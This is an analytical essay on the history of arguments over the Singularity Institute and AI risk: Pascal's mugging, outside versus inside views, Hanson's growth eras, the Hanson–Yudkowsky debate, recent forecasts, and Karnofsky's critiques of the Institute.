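Some supporters of the Institute thought it hardly mattered whether the total was 30 per cent or far less than 1 per cent, because so much was at stake. Their argument relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain. One commenter in the 2010 thread asked whether a person who gave everything they had might reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion, and suggested that this could be enough. If the future could hold a hundred billion billion people, that reduction would save a hundred lives on average.

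Yudkowsky's advice to Kruel also used expected value. He told Kruel to multiply the benefits of each cause by the probability that its claims were true, then give everything to the cause that did the most good per dollar. This is sound advice for a small donor whose probabilities are reasonably accurate, but risky for one who has to invent them. If a donor cannot tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion billion, the expected benefit could be wrong by a factor of a trillion.

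Yudkowsky himself had described the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million billion that he is telling the truth, and he threatens a hundred billion billion people. On average, refusing would lead to 100,000 deaths. If you become a thousand times more doubtful, he can add three zeros to the number of victims.

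You can avoid paying him in several ways. You can let your doubt grow at least as fast as the number he names, since he can easily name a bigger one. This is close to Hanson's reason for discounting warnings, and here a larger claimed consequence does lower the probability. You can also set a limit on how much any outcome counts, though beyond that limit you would be indifferent to further deaths. Or you can point out that paying might be just as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

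People had told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved support even if its probability of success was infinitesimal, and he answered, "I see that as a Pascal’s Mugging and don’t accept it". He also thought that donors should not take very rough estimates at face value. Suppose most charities do between zero and two units of good per dollar, and a rough calculation gives one of them 1,000 units, with a likely error of about 1,000 either way. Under a standard statistical model, in which both the charities and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is still only about 1.001 units because the calculation is so unreliable.

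Defenders of the Institute replied that the probabilities were not tiny. A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* pointed out that across a wide range of probabilities, around 20 per cent for example, a plan is far from certain to succeed but is not a Pascal's mugging. Even the lowest probability of the Singularity that Nielsen considered reasonable was one in 500, and people routinely insure their houses against less likely events. This reply works well against anyone who dismisses AI risk itself as a Pascal's mugging.

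A donor needs to know how likely the money is to help, as well as how large the risk is. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* compares a 60 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity with a 10 per cent chance that something else will. If the other problem is more than six times as easy to solve, a donor should fund work on that one.

One person's share of any large effort is small, but this does not make every donation a Pascal's mugging. Suppose a research programme costs $5 million and would cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. A $1,000 gift pays for one five-thousandth of the programme, so it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 2.5 million. A single vote in a national election may have an even smaller chance of deciding the result, yet voting can be worthwhile because the votes together certainly decide it. In a Pascal's mugging, by contrast, the stranger's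 threat would almost certainly be empty even if a million people paid him.

A donor should first ask how likely the whole programme is to succeed, and where that estimate comes from. A commenter on Kruel's post said that if nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, he might give a 20 per cent chance to a blogger's convincing argument that one would destroy the universe. He admitted that this estimate would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He still thought it reasonable if about one in five such arguments turned out to point to a real problem, but he did not say how he would know that proportion.

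## Arguing from past cases or from mechanism

People have to decide which earlier arguments to count before they can say how often startling arguments turn out to be right. This choice is the main difficulty with the outside view, which means judging a case by what happened in similar past cases, called the reference class. Taking the inside view means judging a case from the mechanism they think is at work. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the days needed for plumbing, tiling and painting and get three weeks. They take the outside view when they ask five neighbours how long their kitchens took and hear answers between six and ten weeks.

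Much of the disagreement about the Singularity arose because some people argued from past cases and others from mechanism. People who compared the Singularity with religious prophecies thought it had almost no chance of happening. Hanson compared it with the farming and industrial revolutions and expected another enormous change, probably within a century. Yudkowsky reasoned about what a machine that redesigns itself would do, and expected a more abrupt change than either revolution.

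### When past cases are a good guide

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes several planning experiments that favour the outside view. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline and completed them one day before. They could have predicted this from experience, since they said, when asked, that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline.

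In 2005 Hanson, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked the Extropians whether they were making the same mistake about technology. He suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Yudkowsky (2005) replied under the same title that no past situation was similar enough. He argued that the outside view needs many cases that are close to random draws from one source, and that people tend to pick an analogy after deciding what the result should be. He concluded that there "is no outside view of when AI will arrive" and that nobody could predict the date, although the title of one of his earlier leaflets had included the year 2025. Hanson answered that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

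### The comparison with religion

The bluntest outside view of the Singularity came from a LessWrong user called taw. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw placed it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and wrote that this class was huge and had a success rate of 0 per cent. The argument has three premises:

1. Belief in the Singularity resembles the belief, common in religions and utopian movements, that a new world is about to begin.
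2. Those earlier beliefs all turned out to be false.
3. Beliefs that resemble one another in this way tend to share the same fate.

Several people who took the Singularity seriously accepted the first premise. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. For most of history people had sought a higher state through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline, but more recently some had sought it through knowledge and technique, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter, and the space colonies proposed in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for the society of the day.

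Yet Brin believed that a Singularity was highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity needed to become wiser quickly to survive. Although this is a good reason to hope for a Singularity, it is no reason to expect one, so Brin made the mistake he had warned against in his history.

Damien Broderick expected the Singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and was embarrassed that this was fairly close to the dates proposed by "the superstitious". He asked whether the whole idea might be a delusion, and called for hard thinking and public debate instead of reverence. Max More likewise thought that the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes for the end of the world, and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically.

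The second premise is weaker than it looks. A class with no successes doesn't justify a probability of zero. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after a hundred failed prophecies the next would have a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. The record also couldn't include a correct prophecy of the end of the world, because nobody would be left to record it. And some predictions of a new world would have been right, such as a prediction in 1750 that machines would transform how nearly everyone lived. taw set such changes aside because they were gradual, but then the record is evidence only against sudden change.

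The third premise matters most. A LessWrong user called Roko explained that a reference class works when visible features go together with the hidden features that decide the outcome. Students who were late with their last three essays will probably be late with the next, because the same habits are at work. But prophecies of a new world failed because nothing existed that could bring one about. The Singularity also promises a transformed life, but that does not show that it also lacks a cause. Roko drew a comparison with cryonics, which promises a very long life, as religion does, but has a scientific theory behind it, as heart transplants do.

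So an idea's resemblance to a false belief is weak evidence about whether its proposed mechanism would work. This is also why Carrico's critique could not settle whether the Singularity would happen. The resemblance does justify extra suspicion of any detail that suits the believers, such as a date within their own lifetimes.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson based his outside view on economic history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to the Extropians list on 5 June, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy seemed to have grown in a series of eras, each with its own steady rate. At the time it was doubling every 15 years. If history was a guide, it might enter a faster era within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

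Hanson set out the evidence in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000. The economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated past world output from population. This method is reasonable for most of history, because people lived close to subsistence and extra output mostly fed extra people. Hanson fitted several curves to DeLong's estimates. His preferred version has three economic eras, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era.

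| Era | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | Not known |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The date for industry is so late because the change from farming is very gradual in the formula, and the new kind of growth doesn't overtake the old until 2020.

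To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that the next jump in speed would be about as large as one of the earlier jumps. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

To estimate the date of the next jump, Hanson assumed that eras last for similar numbers of doublings. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which made the next jump look overdue. Brains had doubled in size 16 times, and if industry lasted for as many doublings, the jump would come around 2075.

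The article used rounder figures and predicted a doubling time of "a week to a month", which does not follow from those figures. Hanson wrote that the economy doubled every 15 years and that earlier jumps had made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Those numbers give a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is far less certain than it looks, because three jumps are very few to build a forecast on. If the jumps are random draws from one distribution, as Hanson assumed, the next is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so there is an even chance that it will be either larger than all three earlier jumps or smaller than all of them. Leaving out brains, which are not economic output, reduces the earlier jumps to two and raises that chance to two in three.

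The data are also thin. Only two of Hanson's 54 data points, both population estimates, cover the time before 10,000 BC, which makes up more than 99 per cent of the period. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor". A commenter on *does economic history point toward a singularity* thought such data so bad that fancy mathematics might give no more insight than ordinary argument.

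The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson's sum of four growth curves fitted the data almost as well as his preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 per cent, but it gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

Hanson tested both versions using only the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the crossover to industry in about 2060. He concluded that the model was less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

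Growth since then has not matched the preferred formula. At the crossover in 2020, output should have been growing at roughly 5.5 per cent a year, about midway between the farming and industry rates, and doubling in about 13 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on later estimates by DeLong, gives 20 years for the doubling that ended in 1995 and more than 20 for the next.

That post also describes the same history without dividing it into eras. The first doubling after AD 1 took about a thousand years, and the next ones took roughly 600, 200, 100 and 40. On this reading, growth sped up fairly steadily until the mid-twentieth century and then stopped speeding up. Extending a steadily accelerating curve gives absurd results. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed,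 and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

Hanson got a different date when he reasoned from mechanism. Four days before his post to the list, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used the supply and demand of investment capital to ask what explosive growth would require. Investors try the best projects first, so growth becomes very fast only if even the worst project they fund earns a huge return. A new technology would therefore have to improve almost every kind of capital. He argued that generating electricity for free would change little at first, because customers pay mostly for delivery. He thought all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half, compared with the fifty years he suggested that same week from the pattern of past eras.

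### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these methods on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

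Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

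Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not redesign their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky compared it to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance someone has already pushed it. The distance then grows exponentially, instead of linearly as it would at a constant speed.

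He admitted that feedback does not always produce an explosion. He wrote that an AI's progress would be flat below some threshold and that the AI would "foom" above it. He could not calculate where the threshold was, so he could not show from the mechanism alone that an explosion was likely. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that later philosophical defences of the idea rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

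Hanson asked for abstractions that people had already tested on other data. An abstraction ignores some details of a thing to bring out others. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, while someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall needs its texture and colour. Neither description is deeper than the other. Thousands of researchers had spent decades applying the ideas of growth economics to many cases, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ideas about "optimization" that he had worked out for himself and few others had used. Hanson therefore thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that his ideas worked.

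Preferring concepts that have already worked elsewhere is a sensible credibility norm, because people can easily invent a concept that fits the one case they care about. But a concept that has worked elsewhere may still not apply to the new case. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI in one group has nearly assumed the conclusion. He thought the closest comparison was the origin of life, because nothing in the universe had copied itself before then, and nobody could have predicted squirrels by studying the history of stars.

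He was most persuasive about Moore's law. Human engineers had kept it going, and they all thought at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he saw no reason to expect the old trend to continue. He recommended a "weak inside view" for new situations like this, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions only where the evidence is lopsided. He was willing to say that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

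Yudkowsky wondered which method had done better when the two conflicted in the past, but could not think of a case. There are cases on both sides. In 1860, a century of shipping records would have shown that news took a week or more to cross the Atlantic. From 1866 a telegraph cable carried it in minutes, as someone who understood telegraphs could have predicted without knowing the exact speed. The nuclear enthusiasts on Brin's list also had a mechanism, since a little uranium releases a vast amount of energy. But they overlooked the cost of building power stations, and past electricity prices would have been a better guide. An inside view is most likely to fail when it leaves out a bottleneck, and someone inventing a mechanism may not know what the bottlenecks are.

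Hanson conceded a 25 to 50 percent chance that growth would not continue roughly in line with his eras. Yudkowsky conceded that it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers comparable with past growth rates. He also said he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, because the causes would not have changed by then.

Neither method led to a correct prediction of the route engineers took. Hanson thought uploading would probably succeed before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. The field's leading systems in 2026 are trained neural networks, which are neither uploads nor hand-coded.

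### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for an argument in which each side picks the reference class that favours it. taw compared the Singularity with failed prophecies and predicted that nothing would happen. Hanson compared it with farming and industry and predicted a much faster economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and predict something far more extreme than either. He pointed out that whatever happens, one side can say afterwards that its class was the right one. In the thread under taw's post, he added "PONG" after putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that "the future will be just like the past" and giving that class a success rate of zero.

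Yudkowsky objected above all to people who used the outside view to end a discussion. In June 2008 Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next great change would be an exception, and said that people like inside views because they can show off what they know. Yudkowsky thought this made it look vain to offer further argument. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the conversation. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually didn't try to stop it.

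Each suggested a way to limit the game. Yudkowsky wanted people to list the past events without labels such as "singularity" or "outside view", and ask how much they could infer about the new case from those bare facts. He thought the step from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI looked weak when written out this way. Hanson wanted both sides to say what their abstractions leave out and how well those abstractions had worked for other people. Yudkowsky's homework example suggests a further check, that the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. A student's next essay passes this check, which is why past essays are a good guide to it. Hanson's eras fail it unless one ignores nearly everything about them except their growth rates.

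People can also argue against the past cases they chose themselves. The LessWrong user RolfAndreassen defended cryonics by comparing it with heart transplants and resuscitation, which save people whom doctors would once have given up for dead. When nobody objected, he himself pointed out that all his examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain.

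If several classes pass these checks, a forecaster can use them all. Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 1 per cent chance if it belongs with prophecies and a 60 per cent chance if it belongs with economic revolutions. If they find the two comparisons equally good, their combined estimate is about 30 per cent. Another person may weight the comparisons differently, but both can see where they disagree.

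### The same split in 2025 and 2026

The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011. According to a sponsor's notice in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, the firm planned a new panel on the question for October 2026. By then, the debaters had far more evidence about AI, but many still disagreed about what to compare it with.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They think AI is important, as electricity was to industry, but that its effects will probably take decades to spread, because organisations have to find uses for it, change how people work and make it safe enough to rely on. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory.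 In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker similarly says that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

The history of electric motors is a good reference class for how fast hospitals and law firms will adopt AI. It is a poorer one for how fast AI will improve, because AI, unlike electric motors, could do the research that improves it. A laboratory could automate most of its research in 2029, and the average office could still work in 2035 much as it does now.

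The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects research to change first. Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, but gave no probabilities for these forecasts.

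Patel's main precedent was mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, in 2026. One precedent is a very small sample, but Patel also argued that the same underlying causes apply to AI research. AI advanced quickly in mathematics because computers can check the answers, and he thought many results in AI research are just as easy to measure. In his view, AI research might even suit AI better, because mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, which AI has shown little sign of producing, while AI companies mostly want methods that work.

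Readers challenged the comparison, and Patel (2026) answered them on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work lies in defining a measure that an AI cannot cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another reader used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and said that GPT-6 could not be his video editor. He expected faster AI research to produce broad ability later.

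Patel's measures answer part of Wu's objection, but they do not make progress equally fast in the two fields. A computer can often check a proof quickly, whereas researchers may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new method works on the largest models. If AI suggests a thousand methods and the company has enough computers to test only ten, the number of computers limits how fast research can advance.

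Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, discussed this with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes much better use of a fixed stock of computers and the gains feed back into research. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence and gave such a singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Patel's summary gives his estimate as around 20 per cent before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

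The gap is smaller than it sounds, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20 per cent to an even chance, and a ratio of 9 would do so from 10 per cent. The two men agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needed a plan either way. Erdil was the more sceptical, yet his figure is close to the one Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky's figure, however, was for a single hand-coded machine taking off without warning.

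Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expected AI that year to be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If, say, Kokotajlo gave full automation in 2027 a 55 per cent chance and Erdil gave it 10 per cent, it would be 5.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, but its absence would be only twice as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. A 2027 without full automation would then be fairly weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view.

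## Credentials, endorsements and publication as evidence

Most people who followed the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could not judge growth economics or AI design for themselves, but they could ask who the two men were, who agreed with them and where they had published. Hanson was a professor of economics, while Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no degree.

Deference means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are, without checking their argument. It works well when people who are wrong struggle to gain high standing. Chess players must beat strong opponents to become grandmasters, so an amateur who cannot follow the analysis should believe a grandmaster who says a position is lost. An astrologer's fame is no reason to trust them, because false predictions can make an astrologer famous as easily as true ones. Standing also stops mattering once people can check the claim,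 so a grandmaster's opinion adds nothing after a computer has found a forced checkmate.

Standing in one subject may be poor evidence of good judgment in another. AI professors earn their standing by building programs that work and publishing results that other researchers accept. This shows that they understand present systems, but nobody gains or loses a professorship over a forecast for thirty years ahead.

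A new subject may have no experts. In early 1896, a few months after the discovery of X-rays, physicists understood the tubes that produced them and doctors understood skin, but no profession had studied what the rays did to people. If physicists and doctors had raised no alarm, that would have been very weak evidence that X-rays were harmless. Much of the argument over the Singularity Institute was about whether AI risk was a new subject like this or one on which computer scientists were already the experts.

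### Sinick on grand claims

Kruel's 2010 question about whether to believe the Institute helped prompt four critical posts that August by Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick argued that the Institute's leaders were damaging their own cause. He thought that when a campaigner makes an unbelievable claim, even a true one, listeners think less of the campaigner and of everything else that person supports.

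Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", but that he knew of nobody who could take over his own project. Outsiders could not verify this, and Sinick thought people were quick to see such remarks as a bid for status. Most of the clever people Sinick had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. Sinick believed this made them less willing to think about human extinction than if they had never heard of Yudkowsky, and that others then avoided the subject for fear of being associated with it. He advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

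Sinick's evidence came from his own acquaintances, and he did not count the people Yudkowsky had brought to the subject. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, thought it had increased interest in the risk overall. As Sinick understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use. This was unfair to the doubters, because far more people believe they are irreplaceable than are, and a sensible stranger should doubt the claim until there is evidence for it.

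Readers also argued about whether LessWrong was a cult. Two of them checked it against the same six warning signs, drawn up by the sociologist Eileen Barker. One concluded that LessWrong was likely a cult, and the other found that between two and four of the signs applied, only one of them strongly. Another reader asked what Yudkowsky's qualifications were. The answers were that he had spent a long time thinking and writing about the problem, and that no field yet existed in which anyone could qualify.

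Sinick then damaged his own credibility in much the same way. He gave Yudkowsky less than one chance in a billion of playing a critical role in the safe-AI project he was working on. A reader roughly calculated the chance as at least one in 10,000, and added that even someone only 10 per cent confident in this calculation should put the chance at about one in 100,000, ten thousand times Sinick's figure.

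That October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick listed eight mistakes. He had begun posting during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, and made personal criticisms before trying other approaches. He had not shown his drafts to a supporter of the Institute. He learned from long conversations with Shulman afterwards that he had misunderstood some of its policies and had not known about some of its useful work. In 2014 he added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying that his picture of the Institute had been "somewhat unrepresentative". He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed, and no longer applicable to MIRI.

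### GiveWell asks for endorsements

Writing for GiveWell (2010) in June, Karnofsky said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a good use of a donor's money.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. He told them that he gave little weight to his own intuitions about their work because he knew so little about AI research, so he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few had said they supported the Institute's mission or thought it could succeed.

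The Institute named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its two most impressive supporters. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised in the past year. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and found nobody.

A large donation is stronger evidence of belief than a friendly remark, because it costs the donor something. But people also donate for reasons unrelated to an organisation's main argument, such as enjoying a conference. Tallinn's search is better evidence than his fame as a co-founder of Skype, since he looked for people who might prove him wrong. However, he judged the rebuttals himself, and few people can produce a good one in a conversation about a subject they have never studied.

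Karnofsky also asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications and commercially successful inventions. He did not think the Institute's mission strictly required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to use it to do something outsiders could recognise, and that trying would test them against something other than their own intuitions. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They had little to show so far, partly because they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky gave up work on a new programming language called Flare. They were warier of commercial inventions, because knowledge that helped people build AI might help someone build a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software.

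The staff's reason for secrecy may have been sincere, but an organisation with nothing to reveal could have given the same reason. Outsiders could not tell which was the case, so they could not count secret insights in the Institute's favour. Murray and his colleagues accepted that Karnofsky's position was fair for an outsider.

In May 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Institute by phone. Karnofsky said he was struggling to find a way to evaluate its team, which had few technical credentials. Tallinn, who had programmed for most of his life, vouched for their intelligence and their grasp of the problem. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the Institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever actually happened.

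### Karnofsky's objections and the replies

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky relied less on other people's opinions. He had talked at length with supporters and critics, and now thought his own objections deserved an answer. Three of them were about the Institute's plan to make AI safe by working out how to give a superhuman machine goals in harmony with what people want.

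Holden Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from an all-powerful machine above 90 per cent, even if the Singularity Institute had written what it thought was an airtight proof that the machine was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He quoted the LessWrong user Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Cryptographers can fix a broken scheme and try again, but the makers of an all-powerful machine might get only one attempt.

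In July 2012 Muehlhauser published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed with Karnofsky that building a safe superhuman machine would be very hard, and added reasons of his own, but he thought that if no one tried, the result would almost certainly be an unsafe one. Karnofsky's objection was therefore a reason to doubt the plan, but not to worry less about the danger.

Karnofsky's next objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. In his terms, a program that calculates which action would best achieve a goal is a tool if it only shows the result to a person, and an agent if it carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, that this was much safer, and that a very capable tool might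 help people solve the safety problem.

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that a tool would be harder to make safe than it sounded. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to trust the tool or do without the cure. He thought building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval, including stability control in cars and programs that trade shares within microseconds. Muehlhauser added that if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

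Each side was partly right. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected tools to do. But by 2026 companies were also selling agents, because many customers want a program to do the work, not just describe it. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents in a race for power, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the Institute's safety theory.

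Holden Karnofsky's last objection to the Singularity Institute's plan was that its scenario depended on a sudden jump to a superhuman machine. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that any safety theory from 2012 became useless. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or meaningless. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser answered that the case for studying the risk did not need a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds. He said the Institute wanted a team of experts who could also judge which research would become obsolete.

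This is a stronger argument for studying AI safety than for giving money to the Institute. Karnofsky replied that donors can check whether a group with a narrow task has completed it, but they have to rely much more on the general ability of a group that promises to do whatever will help, so the Institute's broad mission required more impressive staff.

Karnofsky also had six complaints about the organisation itself.

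| Karnofsky's complaint | His evidence | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | He had read a very large share of the Institute's writing and found no clear answer to his three objections | Agreed in part, and said that clear writing took time and money |
| Few impressive endorsements | Thiel and Kurzweil gave support but seemed to disagree with the Institute's specific views | Agreed, and said the Institute had not tried very hard to get any |
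| Few outside tests | The Institute had few clear goals and no commercially successful inventions | Wanted more tests, but thought most products would be a distraction |
| Unproven belief in its own superior rationality | Staff and supporters had few outstanding achievements | Called rationality a weak predictor of success, but admitted that staff had often overestimated theirs |
| Activities unrelated to its goal | Staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training | Said the Institute first had to attract money and talented people |
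| Theft | The Institute lost $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget | Said two former employees took it, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts |

The complaint about rationality was the most awkward for a community devoted to reasoning well. Some supporters cited the Sequences as proof of Yudkowsky's ability. Karnofsky had read most of them and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play. Muehlhauser was right that rational people often fail for lack of money, health or persistence. But if rationality has so little effect on success, the Institute had less reason to expect its own rationality to help with an extremely hard problem.

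Muehlhauser's most damaging admissions came in his comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate when he started at the Institute as an intern in April 2011. He also wrote that in its first eleven years the Institute had failed to do things recommended in a beginner's guide to running a non-profit, such as making a strategic plan and keeping proper track of its money. Admissions like these are usually more credible than praise, because the speaker has a reason to hide them. But Muehlhauser also had something to gain, since they made the improvements under his leadership look larger.

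The missing accounts were strong evidence that the Institute was poorly managed, but they were almost no evidence about whether a superhuman machine would be dangerous. A badly run observatory can still discover an asteroid on course for Earth. Its poor management is a reason to check its measurements more carefully, but other astronomers can do that without trusting its managers.

### The subject enters academic life

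Karnofsky suspected that computer scientists had good reasons for ignoring the Institute. The closest their profession came to a collective judgement was a report from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The society's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up the panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI, and it met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. That August, Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems.

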